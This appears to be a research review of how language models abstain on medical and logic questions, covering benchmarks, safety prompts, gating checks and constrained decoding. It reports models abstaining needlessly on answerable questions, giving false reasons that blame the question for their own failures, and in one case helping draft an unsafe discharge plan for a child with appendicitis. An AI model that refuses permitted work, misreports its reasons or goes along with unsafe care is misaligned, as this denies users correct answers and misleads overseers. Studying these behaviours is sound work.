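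Adding an abstention option can directly enlarge a set by at most one member. For 18 of the 21 models in the direct-answer test, the average set grew by less than one, so the extra option alone could account for the growth. For 13 of them, the average set grew by less than 20%. The list of options had itself grown by 20%, so these models' sets covered a smaller share of it than before. The small increases don't prove that the models were equally certain in both versions, because a model that had firmly ruled out abstaining would not have included the option in its sets.

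The sets of three Qwen models grew by 1.2 to 1.5 members. The abstention option can account for at most one of these, so the sets must also have gained ordinary answers. The calibration step partly explains this growth. MedAbstain never treats abstention as the correct answer, so any probability that a model gives to abstaining leaves less for the answers that can count as correct. This raises the calibration scores, which loosens the threshold and lets more answers into the sets. These three models abstained on 19% to 38% of intact questions, so the reported link between large sets and frequent abstention is partly a product of the method.

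Removing a fact gives a cleaner comparison than adding an abstention option, because the number of options stays the same. In the four most accurate models (the first four rows of the table), removing a fact enlarged the sets more than adding the option did. For GPT-4.1, removing a fact enlarged them by 0.71 and adding the option by 0.11. The claim that the option matters far more than missing information therefore depends largely on weaker models. Researchers could test the claim directly by adding another wrong answer instead of an abstention option and checking whether the sets grow by the same amount.

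### When the correct answer is missing

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. Their benchmark, MedQAbstain, removes the correct answer from existing medical questions, adds the option "I abstain", and describes the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. State-of-the-art models rarely chose to abstain, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the answer options.

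The two papers differ more in emphasis than in findings. MedAbstain compares its results with a version in which abstention is impossible, so an abstention rate of 3% counts as an increase. In MedQAbstain, abstention is always the right choice, so the same rate would mean that the model failed on 97% of questions. MedAbstain also calls for less abstention, because a model that knows the answer to an intact question should give it, as GPT-4.1 did for about four in five MedQA questions.

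The choice of models probably explains MedQAbstain's low abstention better than the prompt wording does. Without the Qwen models, MedAbstain would also show very little abstention. MedQAbstain's prompt stresses safety while MedAbstain's asks for a best effort, so one would expect the wording alone to produce more abstention in MedQAbstain. Only a test that ran both designs on the same models could show how much each difference contributes.

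*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an older experiment that separates the effect of removing the correct answer from the effect of adding "None of the above" as an option. The researchers tested 28 models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In one version, they replaced the correct answer with "None of the above". In another, they replaced a wrong answer with it, so the original answer remained correct.

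Scores fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" was the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When the option replaced a wrong answer, scores stayed close to normal and the models kept almost the same ranking. The phrase itself therefore had little effect on scores, but the models had trouble rejecting all the other options.

The drop was smallest in mathematics and largest in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can solve a mathematics problem before checking whether its answer is listed, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options with each other, and one of them will always look best.

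Deleting the correct answer can turn another option into a reasonable choice, which is a weakness in every test that uses this method. If a question asks for the stage of development at which an unborn animal has the basic structure of its kind, the answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice, because it is the stage just before. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify and exclude questions of this type (it agreed with human judges on 72% of a sample). Medical exams often ask for the best next step, and the second best may still be defensible after the best is deleted, so some of the choices counted as wrong in medical tests could be reasonable. This objection does not apply when the question is hidden, which makes that part of MedQAbstain especially informative.

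Tam and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of right and wrong responses, including responses to questions with "None of the above" as an option. On MMLU questions where that option was correct, the model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Where the option was wrong, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, because the model had also become more inclined to reject lists that contained the right answer. Average accuracy over both kinds of question rose from 46.3% to 56.2%, and the model's score on unmodified questions hardly changed.

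### "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance"

The wording of the option also matters. When Tam and colleagues changed "None of the above" to "Answer not found", which means roughly the same thing, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 37.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 32.3% to 13.4% for the small Llama model. An option that admits ignorance has a different meaning, and models choose it even less often.

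*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answers to medical questions with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and varied the number of wrong answers beside the phrase. It compared the three phrases across 17 models, of which 15 were open models with up to 72 billion parameters and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The questions came from MedQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions called MedMCQA, and difficult real cases from the medical journal *JAMA* that ask what the reader would do next.

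On the *JAMA* cases with three wrong answers and one abstention option, GPT-5.2 chose to abstain about half of the time when the option was "None of the above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know", and 20% of the time when it was "I need assistance". Picking one of the four options at random would give 25%. The average over all models followed the same order on all three question sets. When the only options were one wrong answer and "I need assistance", the models asked for help just 36% of the time.

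The three phrases make different claims, so it is reasonable for models to treat them somewhat differently. But the only other option in these tests is a wrong answer, which is worse than any of the three. Guo and colleagues suggest that models avoid options that give them less authority, and they suspect that training that rewards helpfulness is the cause. Their experiments measure which options models choose but do not test this explanation.

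In a further test, the models could also choose "None of the above" or "I don't know". The prompt told them to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out all the answers, and "I don't know" if they were too uncertain to make a diagnosis. This is a fair test of whether models can distinguish between the two claims, and they rarely chose "I don't know".

| Average over 17 models | MedMCQA | MedQA | *JAMA* cases |
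|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "I don't know" | 8% | 9% | 5% |
| Chose a wrong answer | 63% | 52% | 71% |

GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases on every set. Guo and colleagues also report that offering this option makes models choose wrong answers more often, but the detailed results are less uniform. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its rate of wrong answers rose by 3 points on the *JAMA* cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. When it reasoned first, the rate fell by 6 points on the *JAMA* cases and rose by 7 on MedQA. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions per set, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. Only four of the 17 models showed the desired effect, with some answers moving to "I don't know". These results suggest that the option's effect on a particular model can't be predicted without testing it.

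*CLEAR* defines a "humility deficit" as a model's accuracy when the correct answer is present minus its abstention rate when the answer is absent. On the *JAMA* cases, this gap generally widened as models grew larger. This is partly arithmetic, because a small model that scores near chance has little accuracy to subtract from. GPT-5.2 has a large gap because it is very accurate, although it abstained more often than many of the small models when the answer was absent. Still, the finding shows that abstention improves more slowly than accuracy as models grow. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap a little. It raised abstention by an average of 2 to 9 points and left accuracy almost unchanged or slightly lower.

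### Telling the model to abstain when unsure

None of the abstention options so far came with a strong instruction to use it. Doctors call it premature closure when they settle on a diagnosis before they have enough information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested whether an instruction could prevent the equivalent error in models. They used 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a collection from medical schools across Africa, and deleted the correct answer from half the questions in each set. They mixed the altered questions with the unaltered ones and did not tell the models which ones had no correct answer.

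The models answered on a short form, where they could leave the choice empty and give a reason for abstaining. The basic prompt allowed them to abstain, while a "safety prompt" required it whenever the model was not highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The safety prompt also included the sentence "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." Handler and colleagues tried no other remedy, apart from a similar version of this prompt for open questions.

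The table shows how often each model committed to an answer when it should not have. For the two question sets, this means choosing a listed answer when none was correct. The last two rows cover 861 health conversations from the HealthBench benchmark and 191 questions that doctors wrote to provoke unsafe advice. Each cell gives the rate under the basic prompt, then under the safety prompt.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
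|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% | 81% → 65% |
| AfriMed-QA | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% | 82% → 66% |
| Health conversations | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% | 25% → 19% |
| Provocative questions | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% | 59% → 51% |

The instruction helped in every case. On the multiple-choice questions, it lowered the average rate from about 70% to 48%. Four of the models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3 improved most but lost more accuracy, which suggests that part of its gain came from abstaining more often in general. Most models still chose an answer on more than 40% of the questions that had no correct one.

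How often a model abstains on multiple-choice questions poorly predicts how cautious it is in conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 abstained most often of the five models on both exam sets and least often on the provocative questions. One provocative question described a five-year-old with typical signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with oral antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 went along with the plan under both prompts, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

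In the health conversations, the models responded to signs of danger much more than to missing information. When an incomplete question suggested an emergency, they failed to urge proper care in 5% to 36% of cases under the basic prompt. When an incomplete question seemed harmless, they answered without asking for more details in 73% to 96% of cases. The basic prompt asked for a "clear, direct" response, which may have discouraged follow-up questions. The figures also depend on grading by GPT-5.4, which was one of the five models tested and had the lowest rate in these conversations. A second grader, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well. Handler and colleagues ran the tests between November 2025 and April 2026, so the figures do not cover models released since.

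### Adding an external check

An external check can block an answer even when the model does not follow its instructions. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient, a software gate, and the two together.

The gate computes three numbers between 0 and 1. A is the agreement among three separate responses to the same question. P measures how similar the response remains when the software rephrases the question. C is the share of the response's content words that also appear in the supplied text. The gate combines them into a support deficit:

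S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

If S exceeds 0.55, the system abstains. In the combined design, it abstains if either the model declines or S is too high.

Hintsanen tested three older OpenAI models on 50 items, ten of each of five kinds. One kind came with enough text to answer the question. The models should have abstained on the other four, which had no answer in the text, two sources that contradicted each other, text on the right topic without the answer, or an unanswerable question with a demand for a confident reply. The table gives the share of the 50 items on which each model hallucinated, which here means answering when it should have abstained or, in one case, answering an answerable question wrongly.

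| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Instruction only | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate only | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Instruction and gate | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The gate failed mainly when sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, and the gate let 7 of the 10 answers through. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for such cases (A = 0.67, P = 0.46, C = 0.26) give an S of about 0.54, just under the limit. The gate measures whether an answer is stable and shares words with the text, and an answer taken from one side of a contradiction does both.

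The instruction failed differently, making GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain on one of the ten answerable items. The combined design made the same mistake. Hintsanen argues that the two mechanisms complement each other, but the results on the 50 items give little support for this. Adding the gate to the instruction changed none of the overall figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and removed one of three hallucinations for GPT-3.5-turbo.

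The gate looked more useful in a second test, which used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and provided no supporting text. With the instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. With the gate alone, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on all 100, so the gate can compensate for a model that follows instructions poorly. With GPT-4o-mini, the combined design abstained on 98 questions, two fewer than with the instruction alone. The difference is presumably random variation between runs, since the combination should block everything that the instruction blocks.

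This stress test cannot show over-abstention, because Hintsanen counts abstention as correct on all 100 questions. A program that printed "ABSTAIN" for every input would get a perfect score. The setup also favours the gate, because without any text C is always 0 and the system abstains unless A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. A model may well answer a question about a common misconception correctly from its training, but that answer would still count as a hallucination here.

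The only evidence on needless abstention is therefore the ten answerable items in the smaller test. The gate wrongly blocked none of them for any model. With so few items, a gate that wrongly blocks a quarter of answerable questions would still let all ten through about 6% of the time.

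## When the option to abstain suppresses correct answers

An abstention option reduces the number of correct answers when a model uses it on questions it could have answered. Zipeng Ling and colleagues measured this effect in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, using logic problems that all had a definite answer. They call it "abstention inflation" and argue that models have learned to imitate abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty.

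### Adding "Unknown" to true/false questions

Ling and colleagues took 500 problems from FLD, a computer-generated set full of nonsense statements, and 500 from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary English. Each problem gives some facts and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the hypothesis is true or false. They posed each problem twice, first with the options "True" and "False", and then with a third option, "Unknown" ("Uncertain" for FOLIO). The models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

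The three main models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. All three are small or fast versions, although Ling and colleagues describe them as frontier models. A partner company hosted the models on its own machines, and Ling and colleagues warn in a note that they performed very differently from the public versions.

With the third option, the models answered "Unknown" to 34.5% of the questions, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Abstention was much more common on FLD (39% to 69%, depending on the model) than on FOLIO (15% to 22%). GPT-5.4-nano had solved 62% of the FLD problems without the option and abstained on 69% with it, so it must have abstained on at least 31% of the problems after solving them the first time. The option also reduced wrong answers from about 21% of questions to 6%.

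Four-option questions gave a very different result. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth choice to questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and logic, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of any set. The medical results fit the low abstention rates that Machcha and colleagues and Cocchieri and colleagues found for most models. Difficulty cannot explain the contrast, because the models rarely chose "Unknown" even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from Chinese civil-service exams on which they had scored only 51% to 73% without the option.

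### Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular"

To test whether the word itself mattered, Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Indeterminate", "I don't know" and two unrelated words, "Triangular" and "Cerulean". The models chose the unrelated words almost as often as "Unknown". The largest change for any model and question set was 6.2 points. Labelling the three options A, B and C also made little difference. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means.

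The prompt weakens this conclusion. For the true/false questions, the researchers added an option and also changed the instruction from "true or false" to "true, false, or undetermined". They kept that wording when the third option was "Triangular", so a careful human reader would also take "Triangular" to mean "undetermined". The four-option questions had no such instruction, which may partly explain why the extra option had so little effect there.

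In a logic problem, "undetermined" is also closer to "the source does not say" than to "I don't know", and adding it makes the task harder. When the only possible answers are true and false, a model can keep searching until it finds a proof, or pick the likelier answer. With "undetermined" as an option, a failed search is some evidence that no proof exists. Ling and colleagues could separate the two meanings by telling the models that every hypothesis is either true or false and offering "I can't work it out" as the third option.

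The models chose "Unknown" more often when it was correct. Both question sets also contain undetermined problems, whose facts don't settle the hypothesis, and the models answered "Unknown" to 85.1% of these, compared with 34.5% of the others. Without the option, every answer to an undetermined problem is wrong. At these rates, the option raises overall accuracy if more than about 19% of the problems are undetermined, because the gain of 85.1 percentage points on those then outweighs the loss of 19.8 points on the rest. The test that found the large drop in accuracy contained no undetermined problems.

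### Asking again without the option

Ling and colleagues then required the models to choose "True" or "False" for the questions on which they had abstained. The models got about 66% right, against 50% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD to 83.4% for the best combination of model and question set.

The second request gave the models a hint as well as another attempt. It was a follow-up message that urged them to pay more attention and told them that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors", which implied that an answer existed. The original test suggests a lower figure. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points with an abstention rate of 34.5%, so on balance only about 57% of the abstentions replaced a correct answer.

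An accuracy of 66% on a two-way choice also leaves room for a lot of real uncertainty. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *a* of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest. Then

0.66 = a + (1 − a) / 2

which gives a = 0.32. On this assumption, the models knew the answer to about a third of the questions on which they had abstained, and had no idea about the other two thirds. Ling and colleagues call 32% a strict lower bound on the share of needless abstentions, but it depends on the assumption. A model with a 66% chance of being right on every question would produce the same accuracy without knowing any answer for certain.

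Under the threshold rule, answering raises the expected score only if confidence exceeds t, so the models should have answered above t and abstained otherwise. The table gives the expected score on 100 of these questions for a model that knows 32 answers and guesses the rest.

| Policy | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | +32 | −36 | −240 |
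| Answer only the 32 known ones | +32 | +32 | +32 |
| Abstain on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Abstaining on everything beats answering everything once t exceeds 0.66. A model that can tell which questions it knows does best by answering those and skipping the rest. If the model instead has a 66% chance of being right on each question, it should answer all of them at t = 0.5 and none at t = 0.75. Abstaining would then be a mistake on a quiz but correct on a task where errors do serious harm.

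In the original test, the "Unknown" option removed 19.8 correct answers and about 14.7 wrong ones per 100 questions. By the same calculation, the option is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.35 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.57.

### The models' explanations

Ling and colleagues also prompted the models to give a reason for abstaining. The options were that the question was too difficult for the model or that the given information was insufficient to determine an answer. The models selected the second reason in 95% to 100% of cases, although every question had an answer. Ling and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the models' abilities and their self-reports.

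The explanation is wrong, but it is consistent with the original reply, because answering "undetermined" to a logic problem already means that the information is insufficient. Ren and colleagues found a similar tendency with a clearer instruction, which told 18 models to state, whenever they abstained, whether the cause was a faulty question or their own limited ability. Many models recognised faulty questions much better than their own limits. On mathematics problems, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 0 out of 100 for recognising its own limits, whereas the version without extended reasoning scored 84.8. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning can lead a model to attribute its own failures to the question.

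Models also seem to represent whether an answer is correct separately from whether the question can be answered. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, confidence in an answer indicates whether the answer is correct, but not whether the question has one. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity recovered much of the information about whether the question has an answer. With a single "Unknown" option, a model has to give the same response when it has low confidence in its answer and when the question has no answer.

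### The written reasoning

If a model works out the right answer and then replies "Unknown", its written reasoning should still point to that answer. To test this, Ling and colleagues used a small language model that classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another. This classifier did not detect the correct answer in 34.4% of the reasoning texts written without the option to abstain and 37.0% of those written with it. This 2.6-point difference is much smaller than the 19.8-point drop in accuracy, so across all questions the reasoning changed less than the final answers did.

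The result looks weaker for the questions on which the models abstained. The small model classified 40.6% of those texts as pointing to the correct answer, 37.4% to the opposite answer and 22.1% to neither. Of the texts that pointed to either answer, only 52% pointed to the correct one, which is no better than chance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the rerun instead.

Their two worked examples also fit poorly with the idea that the model reaches a correct answer and then suppresses it. One FLD problem asks whether "Kendra is presidential". Without the option to abstain, GPT-5.4-nano linked five facts into a proof. With the option, it found the last link but stopped reasoning before it found the fact that would complete the chain, and it answered "Unknown".

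In the other example, from FOLIO, the facts imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone". The hypothesis is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano answered "Uncertain" on the grounds that nothing requires Jack to be an iPhone. Ling and colleagues say that this reasoning matches the official answer, "False", but it shows only that the hypothesis doesn't follow from the facts, not that it is false.

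"False" is correct only if "either … or" means that Jack can't be both human and a phone. If he can be both, the correct answer is "Uncertain". In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) list "either … or" among the recurring ambiguities in FOLIO, though they adopt the exclusive reading. They also corrected 17 answer labels (8.4%) in one part of the set. Some of the abstentions that Ling and colleagues count as errors may therefore be defensible, although label errors at this rate could not account for the results on FLD.

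### Looking at successive layers

A language model normally computes token scores only from the output of its last layer. The logit lens applies the same scoring step to the output of earlier layers, to show which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. Ling and colleagues used this method on three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first had only next-word training. The second had also been trained on examples of instructions with good responses (instruction tuning). The third had gone directly from next-word training to reinforcement learning.

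They compared the score for "UNKNOWN" with the combined score for "PROVED" and "DISPROVED", with and without "UNKNOWN" among the options. Adding the option sharply raised the relative score for "UNKNOWN" in the last 8 of the 33 layers. At the final layer, it multiplied the odds of "UNKNOWN" by roughly 120,000 in the instruction-tuned version (a log-odds increase of 11.7), 220 in the next-word version (5.4) and 1.8 in the reinforcement-learning version (0.6).

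Ling and colleagues interpret this as a late override of an answer that the middle layers had preserved. However, any model that follows instructions should show a large rise, since the first prompt never mentioned "UNKNOWN" and the second explained when to choose it. The comparison shows that the instruction-tuned version reacts most strongly to the option, but not that the reaction is a mistake. The researchers also didn't look for "PROVED" or "DISPROVED" on their own in the middle layers, and they concede that they only infer the right answer was there. The probe used one-word answers, so it can't show what happens after a model has written out its reasoning.

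Another comparison suggests real uncertainty. At the final layer, the instruction-tuned version gave "UNKNOWN" almost the same score on questions where it abstained as on questions it got wrong when it had no option to abstain. The difference was 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, compared with the 11.7 that adding the option contributed.

### Instruction tuning, difficulty and model size

Ling and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma, a family of open models, at four sizes. Instruction tuning made the two smallest models more accurate but also more likely to abstain needlessly. On FLD, each point of accuracy they gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. It also made the two largest models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, more accurate, but had little effect on how often they abstained. The headline figures may therefore not apply to much larger models.

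The researchers suggest that training examples may be the cause. Training rewards a model for abstaining whether it does so because a question has no answer or because the question is hard, and the two kinds of example look the same. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the examples.

Models abstained more often on FLD problems that needed longer proofs, as one would expect if they were uncertain. But they could still abstain on more than 20% of problems that needed only one to three steps. Changing the randomness of the output or the position of the abstention option had only small effects.

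The abstentions were also stable across repeated runs. When Ling and colleagues asked the same questions three more times, the models abstained all three times on 66% of the questions they had skipped before. If the models had abstained independently at random, at their average rate, the figure would be about 8%. This rules out random noise as the main cause. Uncertainty could still be the main cause, because a question that is hard for a model once will usually be hard again.

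### Imitation or uncertainty?

The experiments show that adding an option to abstain can suppress many correct answers, and that the effect depends heavily on the type of question. Harder questions made the models more likely to abstain, the models chose "Unknown" far more often when it was correct, and they had only about an even chance of getting many of the skipped questions right. The experiments therefore don't show that the models were merely imitating abstention.

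Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, give direct evidence that a model's confidence affects whether it abstains. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o's original confidence predicted its abstentions much better than the difficulty or subject of the question did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

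To test for cause and effect, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it answered. They computed the average difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added this difference to raise confidence or subtracted it to lower confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered confidence as far as they could and 7.0% when they raised it, which would not be expected if it were only imitating a surface pattern.

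Abstention still reduced the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, from 63.7% to 30.0%, while wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4%. Every question had a correct answer among the options, but the prompt included a warning that some might not and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Prompts that encourage abstention can evidently lead models to abstain needlessly on many four-option questions.

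The wording of a prompt can affect abstention more than the threshold it states. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. Larger models can also misapply a threshold. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o answered questions with four options, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. Moon notes that it still abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only below 10% confidence.

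Moon also estimated how much the models lost by abstaining. At t = 0.5, models with the "I abstain" line answered only 7% of the questions and scored about 5 points per 100. An external filter that used the models' own confidence, calibrated on the same questions, answered 46% and scored about 18. The models therefore had usable information about which answers were likely to be right, but the wording led them to withhold most of them. These studies suggest that confidence influences which questions a model skips, while the prompt largely determines how many it skips.

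### Anxious questions about medical risks

The wording of a medical question can change whether a model abstains, even when the knowledge needed to answer stays the same. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) wrote simulated patient questions about what terms such as "rare" and "common" mean. They varied the severity of the condition and added anxious language to some questions. Abstention here means that the model did not give a number.

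| Model | All questions | Anxious wording | Severe condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 91.0% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 42.8% | 38.5% |

Anxious wording multiplied the odds of abstention by 4.63, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.25. The odds are the share of abstentions divided by the share of answers, so multiplying them by 4.63 would raise an abstention rate from 50% to 82%. The models gave numbers less often to patients who seemed anxious, even though a patient's anxiety doesn't change the meaning of "rare" or what a model learned about the word in training.

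The missing numbers might not have helped those patients. In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues required the models to give a number, and the average for "common" ranged from 16.5% to 65.5%. European Commission guidance uses the word for side-effect risks of 1% to 10%. For "rare", the models averaged 4.2%, while the official upper limit is 0.1%. Abstention often withheld a misleading figure, but giving the official range could have served patients better. The researchers ran the tests in March 2025, and all four models are now old.

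### Abstention and accuracy across medical fields

An even older comparison, *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, Levy and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models abstain more in the fields of medicine that they know less well. The researchers generated 105,222 multiple-choice questions, called EBMQA, from a database of findings in published studies, and gave every question the option "I do not know". Most questions were numerical, such as which range contains the share of patients with a disease who have a certain symptom. The researchers put 22,000 numerical questions to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Both were early 2024 versions, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

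GPT-4 answered 96% of these questions and got 57% of its answers right. Claude 3 Opus answered 64% and got 61% right. Across medical disciplines, neither model's answer rate had a statistically significant correlation with its accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.12 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.43 for GPT-4, where 1 would mean that the disciplines ranked in the same order on both measures. However, the significance levels imply that the comparison covered only about 14 disciplines, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

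The results for individual questions suggest that Claude 3 Opus did not abstain at random. GPT-4 was right on 59.5% of the 13,867 numerical questions that both models answered. Subtracting these from GPT-4's totals leaves 7,348 questions that GPT-4 answered and Claude 3 Opus declined, and GPT-4 got 51.5% of those right. The questions that Claude 3 Opus declined were therefore harder on average, at least for GPT-4, though Avnat and colleagues found no clear pattern by discipline.

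## Restricting answers to a fixed set of labels

A label list limits what a model can assert, but some ways of applying it are much stricter than others. The simplest way is to name the labels in the prompt, for example "Answer yes, no or not stated." The model can still reply with a full sentence, a reworded label or an invented one.

Some lists are too long for a prompt. SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary for health records, has more than 360,000 concepts, each with its own numeric code. Software can search such a list for the few entries that best match a phrase in the note and show only those to the model. The model can still write something that is not among them.

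Constrained decoding makes forbidden answers impossible because it acts directly on the token probabilities. Developers can also combine the methods, for example by retrieving five candidate answers and blocking all others.

### Blocking tokens and rescaling the rest

Constrained decoding repeats the same steps for each token of the answer:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
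2. The software works out which tokens could continue a permitted answer and sets the probability of all others to zero.
3. It divides each remaining probability by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. It picks a token from those that remain.

For a token with original probability p,

restricted probability = p / Z if the token is permitted, and 0 if it is blocked

where Z is the sum of the original probabilities of all permitted tokens.

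For the discharge note that doesn't mention smoking, suppose for simplicity that each reply is a single token. Without restrictions, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.06, "yes" 0.02 and all other replies 0.92. If the software permits only "no" and "yes", Z is 0.08, and the probability of "no" rises to 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. If the software also permits "not stated", which had a probability of 0.80 without restrictions, Z is 0.88 and the probability of "no" is only 0.06/0.88, or about 0.07.

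| Reply | Unrestricted | Only "no" and "yes" | "Not stated" also permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| "yes" | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| "not stated" | 0.80 | blocked | 0.91 |
| Anything else | 0.12 | blocked | blocked |

The figure of 0.75 means only that the model gave "no" three times the probability of "yes". It can be mistaken for moderate confidence that the man doesn't smoke because it leaves out how unlikely both answers were, which is given by Z. A value of Z as low as 0.08 shows that the model would almost always have replied with something not on the list, so a developer could record Z and send such cases to a person.

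Real labels often take several tokens, which can distort the result further. Suppose the permitted labels are again "no" and "yes", but 0.30 of the unrestricted probability belongs to the reply "no mention of smoking". The first token "no" then has a probability of 0.36, because two replies begin with it. Rescaling raises this to 0.36/0.38, or 0.95. The software then blocks "mention", so the answer ends at "no". The 0.30 that belonged to a reply about missing information has therefore made a definite claim about the patient more likely.

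Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call this kind of blocking myopic, because it checks only whether the next token is valid. The alternative is to rescale whole answers:

restricted probability of an answer = P(answer) / total probability of all permitted answers

This brings "no" back to 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. Software can do this exactly for a short label list by scoring every label in full. Complex formats permit too many answers for that, so researchers approximate the result by drawing many samples.

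### Why blocking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that blocking tokens cannot lower a model's accuracy if the rules permit the right answer and the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without blocking. (This is a different group from the one that described the Commit-Abstain Circuit.)

The proof follows the right answer token by token. Because the rules permit the answer, the software never blocks any of its tokens. At each step it divides the token's probability by Z, which is at most 1, so the probability stays the same or rises. For an answer of T tokens,

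P(right answer, restricted) = P(right answer, unrestricted) / (Z1 × Z2 × … × ZT) ≥ P(right answer, unrestricted)

The probability rises if the software blocks any token that the model might otherwise have chosen along the way. The result also holds if the software always picks the most probable token, since a permitted token that ranks first overall also ranks first among the permitted tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten solved problems, and the eleventh only extracted answers from another model's text. The tasks were mathematics problems and a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four or eight names. With the same prompt and format, accuracy was equal or higher with blocking than without it.

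Rules about the content of the answer helped more consistently than rules about its layout. On the four-name puzzle, Llama-3-8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely before answering. A layout rule did not change this score, but requiring the answer to have exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya"; with the four-letter rule, the answer was "oyaa".

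Some of the other gains reflect strict marking. Gemma-2-9B scored 0% on school mathematics problems when the prompt asked for JSON, a standard data format, and 86.7% when software enforced that format. Without enforcement, the marking software could read only 0.2% of the replies, and Nguyen and colleagues count an unreadable answer as wrong even if it is correct. They acknowledge that this may seem harsh, since they also reject valid JSON wrapped in ordinary code-block marks.

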